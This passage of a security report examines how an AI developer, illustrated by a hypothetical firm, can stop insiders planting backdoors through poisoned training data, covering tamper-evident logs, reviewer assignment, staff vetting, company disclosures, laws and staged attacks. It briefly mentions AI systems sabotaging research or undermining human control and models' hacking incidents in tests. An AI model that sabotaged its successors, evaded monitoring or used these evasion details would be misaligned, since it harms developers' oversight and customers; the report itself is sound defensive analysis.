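eₙ = H(eₙ₋₁ ‖ mₙ)

so that each value depends on every entry before it. An administrator who edits entry 500 changes e₅₀₀ and all later values. They could recalculate the rest of the log to hide this, so the system should send the latest value every few minutes to a place they don't control, such as write-once storage run by another team. The edited log will then disagree with the copy.

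Linked entries don't help if an administrator prevents an entry from being written, so the training and release services should wait for the log to confirm each entry before they act. No new training run or release can then start while the log is down. Someone who wants to disrupt the company could therefore target the log, so it needs a backup.

A company sometimes has to delete part of a record, for example because it contains personal information. SLSA permits this in source code histories only for legal or privacy reasons. It recommends that an administrator and at least one other trusted person carry out the deletion together and log it. SLSA also treats a control as broken if someone switches it off, even briefly, and starts counting its protection again from the first version after it is switched back on. An auditor at Pellworth could use the same approach to find changes merged while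 the review rule was off.

BAB lets a developer override the check when an outage makes it necessary to run unreviewed code. The developer has to give a reason, which BAB logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. BAB also alerts the central security team and the team responsible for the service. A daily check then looks for programs still running under an override.

Even a brief override could do lasting harm at a model developer, because a model with access to training data might affect its successors in an afternoon. An insider could also cause an outage to get emergency powers. Pellworth can limit the danger by letting a single engineer restore any previously approved model and prompt, but never install a new one. Most emergencies call for going back to a version that worked, and for the rest the company can pay two people to be on call.

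Pellworth can't introduce all of this at once. Lees and Chuvakin recommend starting in a monitoring mode, which logs what the rules would have blocked, and then enforcing one simple rule before adding others. They also warn against staying in that mode for long. Google at first used BAB only for monitoring, and its operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rules almost immediately for new projects. Pellworth's simplest first rule would allow its serving machines to run only weights signed by the release service. One infrastructure engineer can now replace a model alone, and this rule would prevent that even before the company had completed any training records.

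## Vetting, divided authority and the problem of senior insiders

Pellworth's checks on data, code and weights depend on the people who approve changes and the people who administer the approval system. The company therefore has to choose these people carefully, limit what each of them can do alone, and have a way to notice if one of them turns against it.

### Limiting what one person can change

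Under a rule of least access, employees have only the permissions their current work requires. A company worried about theft mainly restricts read access, but write access matters more for preventing backdoors, and wide read access can even help expose them. An employee who can see a colleague's fine-tuning examples might sell them to a rival, but might also notice that the examples for one dairy look odd. Pellworth should therefore restrict write access first.

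Permissions also accumulate. An engineer who moved from the data team to the product team two years ago may still be able to edit both teams' files because nobody remembered to remove the old rights. Pellworth can make each permission expire after 90 days unless the person responsible for the asset renews it.

Separation of duties means that nobody controls both an action and the check on it. At Pellworth, a single post-training researcher still controls the examples, the grader and the resulting checkpoint. A second approval at each step would help less than it seems, because the same careless colleague might approve all three. If the people who write examples cannot edit graders, and neither they nor the grader team can release a model, an insider has to deceive several teams. The drawback is that a researcher who finds a fault in a grader has to ask someone else to fix it.

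Former staff have described wide internal access at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own, because OpenAI kept most of the code in one repository. Three people also said that employees often modified internal tools, including the closed environments for testing new models, and that these changes did not always go through security testing. The second complaint is more relevant to backdoors because it concerns modifying tools rather than viewing project details.

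OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. It also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Neither side described who can alter training data or checkpoints, so the exchange does not show how easily an insider at OpenAI could plant a backdoor.

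### Choosing the reviewer

Suppose 200 Pellworth employees can review changes. One of them wants to submit a poisoned change and has one accomplice among the other 199. If authors choose their own reviewers, she picks the accomplice and the change always passes. If the system picks a reviewer at random, she gets the accomplice once in 199 tries on average.

That sounds safe, but over 100 tries the chance of drawing the accomplice at least once is

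1 − (198/199)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 40%.

An insider can repeatedly try to get a backdoor through review only if her failed attempts go unpunished. If she can withdraw a review request and get a new reviewer, she can try again without penalty, so the system should keep the first reviewer assigned and log every withdrawal.

Honest reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose each one misses 30% of well-disguised changes, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that one poisoned change passes.

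| Approval rule | Without an accomplice | With one accomplice |
|---|---|---|
| Author chooses one reviewer | 30% | 100% |
| System picks one reviewer | 30% | 30.4% |
| System picks two reviewers | 9% | 9.2% |

When insiders can't choose who reviews their changes, having an accomplice among the reviewers makes little difference. Pellworth has much more to gain from adding a second reviewer, or from helping reviewers catch more, than from looking for conspiracies among its staff.

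The second reviewer may help less than the table suggests. Suppose one poisoned change in ten is so well disguised that nobody would catch it, and each reviewer misses 30% of poisoned changes overall. Two reviewers would then both miss about 14% of poisoned changes, and adding a third would reduce this only to 11%. At that point Pellworth should spend its money on better tests instead of more reviewers.

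Repeated attempts also remain a problem. At 9% per attempt, ten attempts give the insider about a 60% chance of getting at least one through. A reviewer who spots a missing security check will usually just ask the author to add it. Pellworth should record such faults so that someone can notice if one author keeps making the same kind of mistake.

Choosing reviewers at random also works badly if few people understand the code. With only eight specialists, including the author and her accomplice, the accomplice is chosen one time in seven. A single random reviewer would then let through 40% of poisoned changes, and two would let through 15%. Collusion is therefore a serious concern again for small teams. Pellworth could bring in one reviewer from a neighbouring team, even if that person understands the code less well.

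### Vetting people according to their access

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for vetting staff at AI developers. It is a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading developers. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND (2024) defined for protecting model weights from theft, and is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. RAND's work did not cover integrity, but the draft does, and it lists a model's inputs among the assets to protect because attackers could use them to plant backdoors.

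The draft assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. The level depends on the position's access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure, and the company reviews it every year. Each level includes the obligations of the levels below it and adds its own.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
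|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Background disclosure form, new screening every 18 months, periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Same form and same kinds of monitoring, with more frequent screening | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | More frequent screening and closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
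| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Acknowledgement of the two-person rule, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Interviews, new screening every 13 months, intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is modelled on the SF-86, which the American government uses to vet people for sensitive posts, but a private company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. A move to a more sensitive job or a warning from monitoring triggers early rescreening. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present there at all times.

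Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited and that companies may need government help. A later version of the rule, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, sets out two options. The government could investigate staff and decide whom to trust, which would give the strongest assurance but might require new law, or companies could use the five levels themselves. The task force describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research, so even a company that adopted the whole scheme would be using experimental methods at those levels.

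The levels need some adjustment for backdoors. The employee who targeted the dairy wrote fine-tuning examples and may never have needed to open the weights. If Pellworth ranked jobs mainly by access to the finished model, she might have received only light vetting. Pellworth should instead rank jobs by what each person could change and how many other people would see the change before release. By that measure, someone who works alone editing graders belongs near the top. An outside labeller whose work always gets a second reading can stay near the bottom, which helps because Pellworth could not realistically interview the referees of every labeller its suppliers hire.

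### How well vetting and monitoring catch insiders

There is little evidence on how often these measures work. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper that applies lessons from personnel security to AI, describes human insider risk as hard to understand and manage even after many decades of effort. Most public evidence consists of individual cases of theft or spying.

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about the company's AI technology for the benefit of China, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors said he had also founded one Chinese company and been offered the post of chief technology officer at another, without telling Google about either. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing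 AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reports that he resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of one of the companies. Google's surveillance footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge, so a badge record alone does not show who was in the building.

The second case is still before the courts. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on OpenAI's product team, with illegally using a device to intercept conversations. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) describes a thumb-sized recorder that security staff found on 30 September. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a room where executives held meetings and briefed government officials.

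Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI during September. They believe many of these involved possible trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Alfozan, who is from Saudi Arabia, has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for the country. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that in early December he was free on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke.

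He is charged with eavesdropping, not with tampering with a model, and OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, the case is still relevant to detection. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, says that he recorded more than 160 hours over three weeks and that staff found the device during a routine check.

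According to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device*, prosecutors also cite questions he allegedly asked an internal tool about meeting rooms and where executives met. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the questions raised an alarm at the time. The logs apparently became useful once somebody had found the device and knew what to look for.

Both cases suggest that companies may learn about an insider late and partly by luck. But they can't show how often vetting and monitoring fail, because no court case results when vetting turns away an applicant or monitoring deters an employee. There is even less evidence about backdoors. A poisoner may do nothing except her ordinary work, whereas a thief has to copy something and a spy has to plant a device.

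### Monitoring changes as well as copying

Checking people only when they join is not enough. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Aviv Nahum, chief executive of a company that sells insider-risk software, argues that companies traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust whatever they do, which can miss threats that develop over time. He has a commercial interest in this view, but it is hard to dispute, because an employee may join in good faith and later acquire a grievance, a debt or a foreign contact.

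The American standards body NIST, whose guidance the SL5 draft reproduces, points to compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as lasting resentment or conflicts with colleagues. The draft therefore calls for an insider-threat programme that brings together security, legal and human-resources staff and can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. The evidence covers only some insider crimes, though, and an insider recruited by a foreign state has good reason to get along with colleagues.

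Monitoring for theft focuses on large downloads and files leaving the network. Pellworth also has to watch for unusual changes, such as an edit to a filter by someone who doesn't normally work on it, examples added an hour before a data set freezes, or a login to a training machine during a run. It should also log what staff ask its internal AI tools. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends logging inputs and outputs for export control, but the logs could also help investigate backdoors, for example by showing that someone asked a model how to get examples past the company's filter.

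Most alerts will concern innocent people. Suppose one of Pellworth's 400 employees is malicious, and monitoring flags 80% of malicious employees and 5% of honest ones each year. It would flag about 20 honest people and probably the insider. Even with these generous figures, fewer than one in twenty flagged employees would be guilty. Someone should therefore check the records of a flagged employee's changes before anyone questions or suspends them, unless the danger is immediate.

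### Departures and protected reporting

A company worried about backdoors has to consider whether departing employees have left any behind, in addition to the usual concern that they will take confidential information. AI employees often move between rivals, and xAI has sued an engineer who went to OpenAI, claiming that he took confidential files. The SL5 draft requires restrictions on custodians after they leave, but these do not remove poisoned examples already in a training set that will be used the following month.

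When someone gives notice, Pellworth should immediately remove their permission to change data, code and weights, but leave them enough read access to hand over their work. It then has to cancel their keys and any agents or scheduled jobs that still run with their permissions. A second person should recheck the sensitive changes that the person leaving made or approved in their last few months. These steps may feel insulting to a loyal colleague, so it is better to apply them to everyone who leaves.

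The first person to notice tampering may be a labeller or a junior engineer who thinks a batch of examples looks wrong. They need a way to report it that does not go through their manager, who may be responsible for the batch. Pellworth could name a board member and an outside lawyer to receive such reports, and forbid retaliation against anyone who makes one in good faith. Its confidentiality agreements should explicitly allow these reports.

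Employees also need to be able to report approaches from outsiders. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI has trained staff with the story of a stranger who befriends an employee at a playground, regularly bringing a child along, and turns out to be a spy. An employee in that position will speak up sooner if the company treats the report as help rather than a reason to suspect them.

A reporting channel is of little use if nobody acts on the reports. The five people who spoke to Reuters said that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and other attackers, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. Pellworth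 could require a written answer to every report within, say, two weeks, and give the board a list of those still unanswered.

### Executives and security administrators

Suppose Pellworth's chief executive asks the head of post-training to add 300 examples before Friday's release, saying that they are for an important customer and that the details are confidential. Two researchers approve the examples, and the system records both approvals with valid signatures. Both researchers ultimately report to the chief executive. She got the examples added without breaking a rule or touching a file, which is the kind of influence Banerjee and Aarne warn about.

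Security administrators have more direct power, because they grant permissions, manage signing keys and read the alerts. One of them could give herself review rights, approve a change, and remove the rights an hour later. She could also suspend the access of a colleague who started asking questions. Under the SL5 draft, a company's chief security officer or site security manager certifies that its protected facilities meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues themselves leave open whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

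No account, including the chief executive's, should be able to switch off a security control on its own. Granting a sensitive permission should require two administrators who report to different senior managers, and the people who read monitoring records should not be able to grant any access. For the most sensitive changes, at least one approver should be someone whose pay and promotion the requester doesn't control. The weakness is that a chief executive can usually reorganise the company, and so can replace an approver who refuses with someone more willing.

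**Alerts beyond management.** The system could notify the board or an outside party whenever someone disables a control, uses emergency powers, or removes a person who had refused an approval. Detecting such a removal requires human-resources records, since training logs would not show it. But directors may not understand the alert, and will probably ask management to explain it. In a founder-controlled company, they may owe their seats to the person they are supposed to watch. An outside firm is harder to pressure, although Pellworth would still choose and pay it. Either recipient would learn to ignore alerts that came too often, so Pellworth should send them only for events that ought to be rare.

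**Records held elsewhere.** Pellworth already copies the latest hash from its log to another team's storage, but executives may control that team too. An outside custodian could hold the hash instead without learning any secrets, because it reveals nothing useful about the entries. But a deleted log can't be restored from a hash. The custodian would need an encrypted copy of the entries, with the key held by someone else, and each extra copy must also be protected from theft. Even a perfect copy wouldn't help with the 300 examples, because it would show two genuine approvals.

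Staff can also act as a check if they know how often their leaders overrule the controls. *A red line and oversight framework for government AI*, a proposal about how companies supply AI to governments, proposes that an oversight body send all AI employees a yearly report. The report would state how many times leadership overrode a finding that the company had broken its own standards. Pellworth could publish the same count for security decisions, and an employee who had witnessed an override would know that a count of zero was false. However, an executive can keep the count low by persuading reviewers not to object.

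Together these measures would force a dishonest executive to involve more people and leave more traces. That should deter some executives, and it gives an honest subordinate grounds to refuse. The measures fail if the executives and the board collude, because the company's whole leadership is then dishonest.

### What these measures cost

Requiring a second review of every change slows research. If each of the 200 people with review rights submits three changes a week and a review takes half an hour, the second reviews take 300 hours a week, the work of more than seven full-time engineers. Pellworth can reduce this by requiring two reviewers only for data, graders, training code, release and the security controls themselves. Competition still makes companies reluctant to slow down. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI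 appears to have accepted some of that sacrifice since. One person told Reuters that in August 2026 a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure.

Monitoring and background checks also intrude on people's lives, and the law limits them. In California, an employer that buys an investigative report on someone must disclose the scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the person request a copy. A witness told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give companies only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but an employee who lost a job over a false report would have no way to correct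 it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether monitoring staff is feasible in California and Illinois.

Foreign employees are likely to bear most of the suspicion. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, so a company that distrusted them all would lose much of its staff. In June 2026, after an export order on two of its models, Anthropic cut off access even for its own foreign employees until the government lifted the order about two weeks later. Just Security recommends looking at conduct and contacts, such as continuing business ties with a foreign state, and checking people more thoroughly the more access they have.

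William Pernik, one of Alfozan's lawyers, objected to the attention paid to his client's nationality. "Where someone was born is not evidence of anything," he told The National in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). Suspicion based on origin would also miss insiders with other motives, such as the intern whom ByteDance accused of sabotage, who was allegedly angry about how the company allocated resources. And staff who expect distrust are less likely to mention that an official from their home country has contacted them.

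Restricting access also concentrates knowledge and power. The SL5 draft requires at least one SenL-5 custodian to help approve any operation on the weights. If Pellworth has only four custodians, an attacker knows whom to recruit, and few other people understand the work well enough to notice a problem. NIST advises rotating the duty of approval to make collusion harder, which works only if there are enough people to rotate. Pellworth could train eight custodians and have the system choose among them at random, but it would have to vet and watch twice as many people at the highest level.

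## What developers disclose and what the law requires

A customer who wants to know whether a developer guards against its own insiders usually has to start with what the developer says. This is weak evidence, because a careless or dishonest company can make the same claims as a careful one. But employees, journalists and regulators can compare a specific claim with what the company does.

### Anthropic's policy on insiders

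Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions matched a model's capabilities to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic first applied the third level, ASL-3, to a released model in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the aim of the security measures as "protecting model weights from being illicitly obtained", or stolen.

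That same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic counted insiders as sophisticated if they had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. At Pellworth, that would include every infrastructure engineer who can replace a checkpoint.

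Anthropic's reasons for the change concerned theft. It thought people seeking help with weapons were more likely to jailbreak a model than to obtain stolen weights, so the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. For models that automate AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the AI systems themselves. This reasoning does not apply to backdoors, because one employee can affect every user without stealing anything.

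Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Under this version, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use its systems to cause a catastrophe. This applies once AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. The argument has to allow for unauthorised changes to models, and the developer's controls should restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

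This wording covers both tampering and the executives Banerjee and Aarne worry about. However, it is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That is a serious argument against a unilateral pause but a weaker one for postponing insider controls, since requiring a second approval for a new checkpoint is far less of a burden than stopping development.

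### Which of Anthropic's controls address tampering

Anthropic publishes its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, where it defines security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models", a broader aim than in 2025. Under the policy, the roadmap's targets are public goals rather than hard commitments. The table sorts some of the company's published controls by the danger they mainly address.

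| Control | Main danger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Several people approve access to weights | Theft | In a non-binding plan of October 2024 |
| Restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models | Theft | Set up by November 2026 |
| Check that outputs come from a particular set of weights | Tampering | Prototype completed by October 2026 |
| Check a sample of post-training data against the rules for Claude's behaviour | Tampering | No longer routine |
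| Central records of critical development work | Both | Target of 1 January 2027 |
| Major hardening of internal systems | Both | Target of 1 July 2027 |

The 2024 plan is the most detailed of these disclosures. Anthropic also listed an insider-threat programme, provenance records for software packages and simulated insider attacks. It said that many of the measures were already in place, but not which ones. Its stated reason for requiring several approvals was to reduce the risk of someone taking the weights. The rule would also hinder tampering if it covers write access.

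The check on outputs is aimed at attackers who change or replace a model after training. It would not reveal a backdoor that entered through the training data, because the outputs would still come from the approved weights. While building the check, Anthropic began signing all the text its models exchange internally, which caught one rare and harmless fault.

Anthropic ran a separate check of training data for gross conflicts with Claude's constitution, the company's public statement of how the model should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat on another sample also found nothing. These results are mildly reassuring about crude tampering, but a few pieces of slightly weak code for a dairy would hardly look like a gross conflict, and the sample might not include them. If Pellworth checked one example in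 a thousand, it would miss all of an insider's 300 bad examples about three times in four.

Vetting is a smaller part of these plans. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of former targets, includes a February 2026 list of possible security projects, one of which was a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk roles. Anthropic chose two other projects, though it may still vet people in these roles.

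### Risk reports and recent changes

Anthropic has also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. These reports matter more than the roadmap in one respect, because the company commits to either keep the safeguards it describes or report noteworthy departures from them. An earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage excluded threats that involve intentional harm by humans. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does claim that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low", but it discusses this claim in less than a page, compared with about 12 pages on whether severe misalignment might have arisen unnoticed.

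The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another gap that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms that collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the gap, but even an honest description of the filters could have misled readers during those 11 months, which is a reason for caution about relying on any company's account of itself.

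Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November 2026. Anyone relying on the policy should therefore check which thresholds Anthropic now considers crossed.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and was replacing outside software with its own. Replacing that software could reduce the risk of tampering through outside libraries, while new clusters are meant to make it harder for hackers to steal weights and technology.

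### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published framework for severe risks, also recognises insiders as a threat. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as requiring safeguards to withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)". This wording does not exclude any kind of insider, but it does not include specific controls or a date. OpenAI was more specific when it replied to former staff's complaints about wide internal access, but it did not say who can change the weights or the training data.

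Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes example safeguards for internal uses in which a model, rather than an employee, might undermine human control. Google's accounts of Binary Authorization for Borg cover insiders in much more detail. But because of the exception for experimental machine-learning code, the rules for ordinary software may not apply to every training run.

xAI made its promises after someone had already tampered with Grok's system prompt. Outsiders can partly test its promise to publish the prompts by comparing Grok's behaviour with the published text. All the promises concern the prompt and the bot's answers, so they give little assurance about training data or weights.

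### What the law asks

| Rule | What it asks | Force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers securing unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Substantially the same as SB 53 | Law, effective 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Protection against "insider threats", which include models that steal weights or commit "sabotage" | Binds companies that sign |
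| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |

California's wording is unusually direct because it mentions both modification and internal parties. But it might not cover the dairy's backdoor, because the employee changed the training data and an authorised training run then changed the weights. A company could protect its weights exactly as its framework describes and still do little to protect its data, graders or system prompts.

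SB 53 and the RAISE Act also set no minimum standard. Delaney and colleagues explain that a company has to describe its practices and then follow its own description. If Pellworth wrote that one engineer may replace a checkpoint alone, it could allow this and still comply. This may discourage companies from giving details, since each specific promise is one more they could break.

Companies may also keep their legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. Anthropic's policy refers readers to a separate framework for its compliance with SB 53. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the language about the chief executive would be of little use to a regulator enforcing the law.

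Both state laws require developers to review their safeguards before they deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally", and to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Internal use matters for backdoors because a model can damage its successors before any customer uses it.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It counts an unauthorised change to a model's weights as such an incident only if the change results in death or bodily injury. A company that found a backdoor before anyone was hurt would not have to report it under this rule, unless another part of the definition applied.

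Smaller developers may fall outside these duties altogether. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per weight for each token, so a model with 70 billion weights, like Pellworth's, would reach the limit only after

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 238 trillion tokens.

At 20 tokens per weight, Pellworth would train on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Thousands of firms could therefore depend on a coding model that the law does not cover.

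The EU code's reference to sabotage is broader than SB 53's reference to weights. Companies that sign the code must also describe to the European AI Office all the security measures they have implemented. Companies that do not sign must show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Customers do not automatically see what the office receives.

The White House accord is the weakest of the five. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Donald Trump and leading technology companies had signed it. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An outside auditor could examine a company's insider controls under the accord, but nobody can enforce it in court if the company declines the audit.

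The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a revision on 19 November. The revision would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

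The full text of the revision had still not been published by the end of November. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A developer should keep preparing for the state requirements.

### Reporting insider risk to regulators

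Delaney and colleagues propose a common report format that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. Each report would argue, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to use inside the company. A company would write a new report when it started using a substantially riskier model, and would update the report within 14 days if an important part of the argument stopped being true. Otherwise it would report every three months.

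For insiders, the report would cover means, motive and opportunity. On means, the company would compare the help its internal model could give a malicious employee with the help already available from public models. Evidence on motive would include vetting procedures, records of security violations and statistics from the insider-risk programme. On opportunity, the company would report how many people have each level of access, how it monitors them, and what prevents misuse or manipulation by outsiders.

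The proposal counts malicious changes to models, including poisoned data and corrupted training code, as an insider threat. But its evidence on means is poorly suited to backdoors, because tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer show little about an engineer who wants to alter the model itself. The engineer needs write access and some knowledge of training, and may not need the model's help. A report on backdoors should therefore focus on opportunity, and count the people who can change each asset separately from those who can only read it.

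The standard of proof also needs adjusting for backdoors. Delaney and colleagues ask companies to show that an internal model adds no meaningful risk beyond that of public AI systems. This works for a model that might help a criminal, because the criminal could use a public model instead. A backdoor in Pellworth's next release, however, would create a new danger for the company's customers regardless of what other models were available.

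Two of their general rules would help with any kind of insider. Reports should present the strongest arguments against their conclusions and explain why any evidence was left out. Without that explanation, a regulator can't tell whether a company considered the number of people with write access irrelevant or never counted them.

### How much to keep secret

Delaney and colleagues want companies to send this insider evidence to regulators in a confidential annex. They reason that publishing details of access rules, monitoring and vetting could show a malicious insider how to get around them. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems.

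That argument is much stronger for some details than for others. If Pellworth's serving machines reject every model without a valid signature, an attacker gains little from knowing the rule, but an attacker who knew exactly which edits trigger an alert could avoid making them. Pellworth could therefore publish its main rules and the number of people who can override them, but keep filter thresholds, test items and alert settings confidential.

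Secrecy also works less well against insiders than against outsiders, because employees learn many of the details at work. Anthropic removes some information from its public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, but shares the full version with all full-time employees. It has become more cautious with its risk reports. Its policy used to require sharing the complete version with all staff who had regular clearance, but since July 2026 it has required sharing it with at least 200 employees. This change gives a malicious employee less information, but it also leaves fewer colleagues able to notice if the public version is misleading.

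An outside reviewer can reduce the conflict by reading material withheld from the public. Anthropic shared confidential evidence on Opus 4.6 with METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. Otherwise, a full review is required only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

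### Five questions for judging a disclosure

1. Which people does it cover, and does it leave out contractors, administrators or executives?
2. Does it address changes as well as theft, and to which assets?
3. Which named control would prevent a harmful change or reveal it?
4. Is the control working now, and what follows if the company misses its date or drops the plan?
5. What evidence can someone outside the company check?

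In its roadmap of 19 October 2026, Anthropic says it wants to move towards an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. It aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.

The goal has no stated exceptions, but it does not mention executives or specify who would receive an alert about one. The meaning of "insider" is also somewhat unclear. Readers of an earlier version of Anthropic's policy disagreed about whether the word covered people at the data-centre companies that run Anthropic's models.

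Anthropic's reasons for recording "critical" activities address tampering well. It cites theft and sabotage, and also wants to ensure that nobody has manipulated its training. That aim should cover data and code as well as weights, although "critical" could be defined narrowly or broadly.

Monitoring, the named control, can reveal a change but does not stop it. In the dairy case, the records would help investigators find the bad examples once a customer complained. The AI might not raise an alarm earlier, because the employee was doing her usual work. Anthropic's monitoring has missed serious incidents before. According to a letter from U.S. Rep. Casar's office, the earliest of Anthropic's AI hacking incidents went undetected for about three months. Those incidents involved models acting during tests, so they are only indirect evidence about human insiders.

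Anthropic can change the goal's date. In May 2026, for example, the company moved the deadline for one security project from 15 May to 30 September. It published the change and its reasons, so outsiders can follow what happened, but customers have no remedy.

Outsiders have little evidence to check so far. Anthropic plans to publish the status of the work and its main findings in risk reports, with at least one outside reviewer. A useful report would include which activities the records cover, who can alter the records, and how many planted test changes the monitoring caught. Until such a report is published, customers can take the goal as a sign that Anthropic takes tampering seriously, but not as a reason to trust a particular model.

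## Staged attacks and independent audits

Engineers usually test a control against the misuse they had in mind when they built it, but someone who did not build it may try a kind of misuse they did not consider. In a staged attack, an authorised tester attempts a forbidden change to see whether the company's controls stop it. In an audit, an independent examiner checks how the company handled the changes its staff actually made.

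### A staged insider attempt

Suppose Pellworth gives a tester the permissions of an ordinary post-training researcher and asks her to get 20 harmless examples into the next fine-tuning run. Each example answers a question about an invented cheese, whose name makes the examples easy to find again.

A reviewer who approves a tester's harmless examples has made no mistake, so the tester also has to break a rule about how data gets in. Pellworth can separately test whether reviewers spot bad content by planting faults that the system blocks from being merged.

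Only three people know about the test: the director who authorised it, a lawyer, and a controller who runs it. The reviewers and the staff who read alerts do not know, because people who expect a test look harder than usual.
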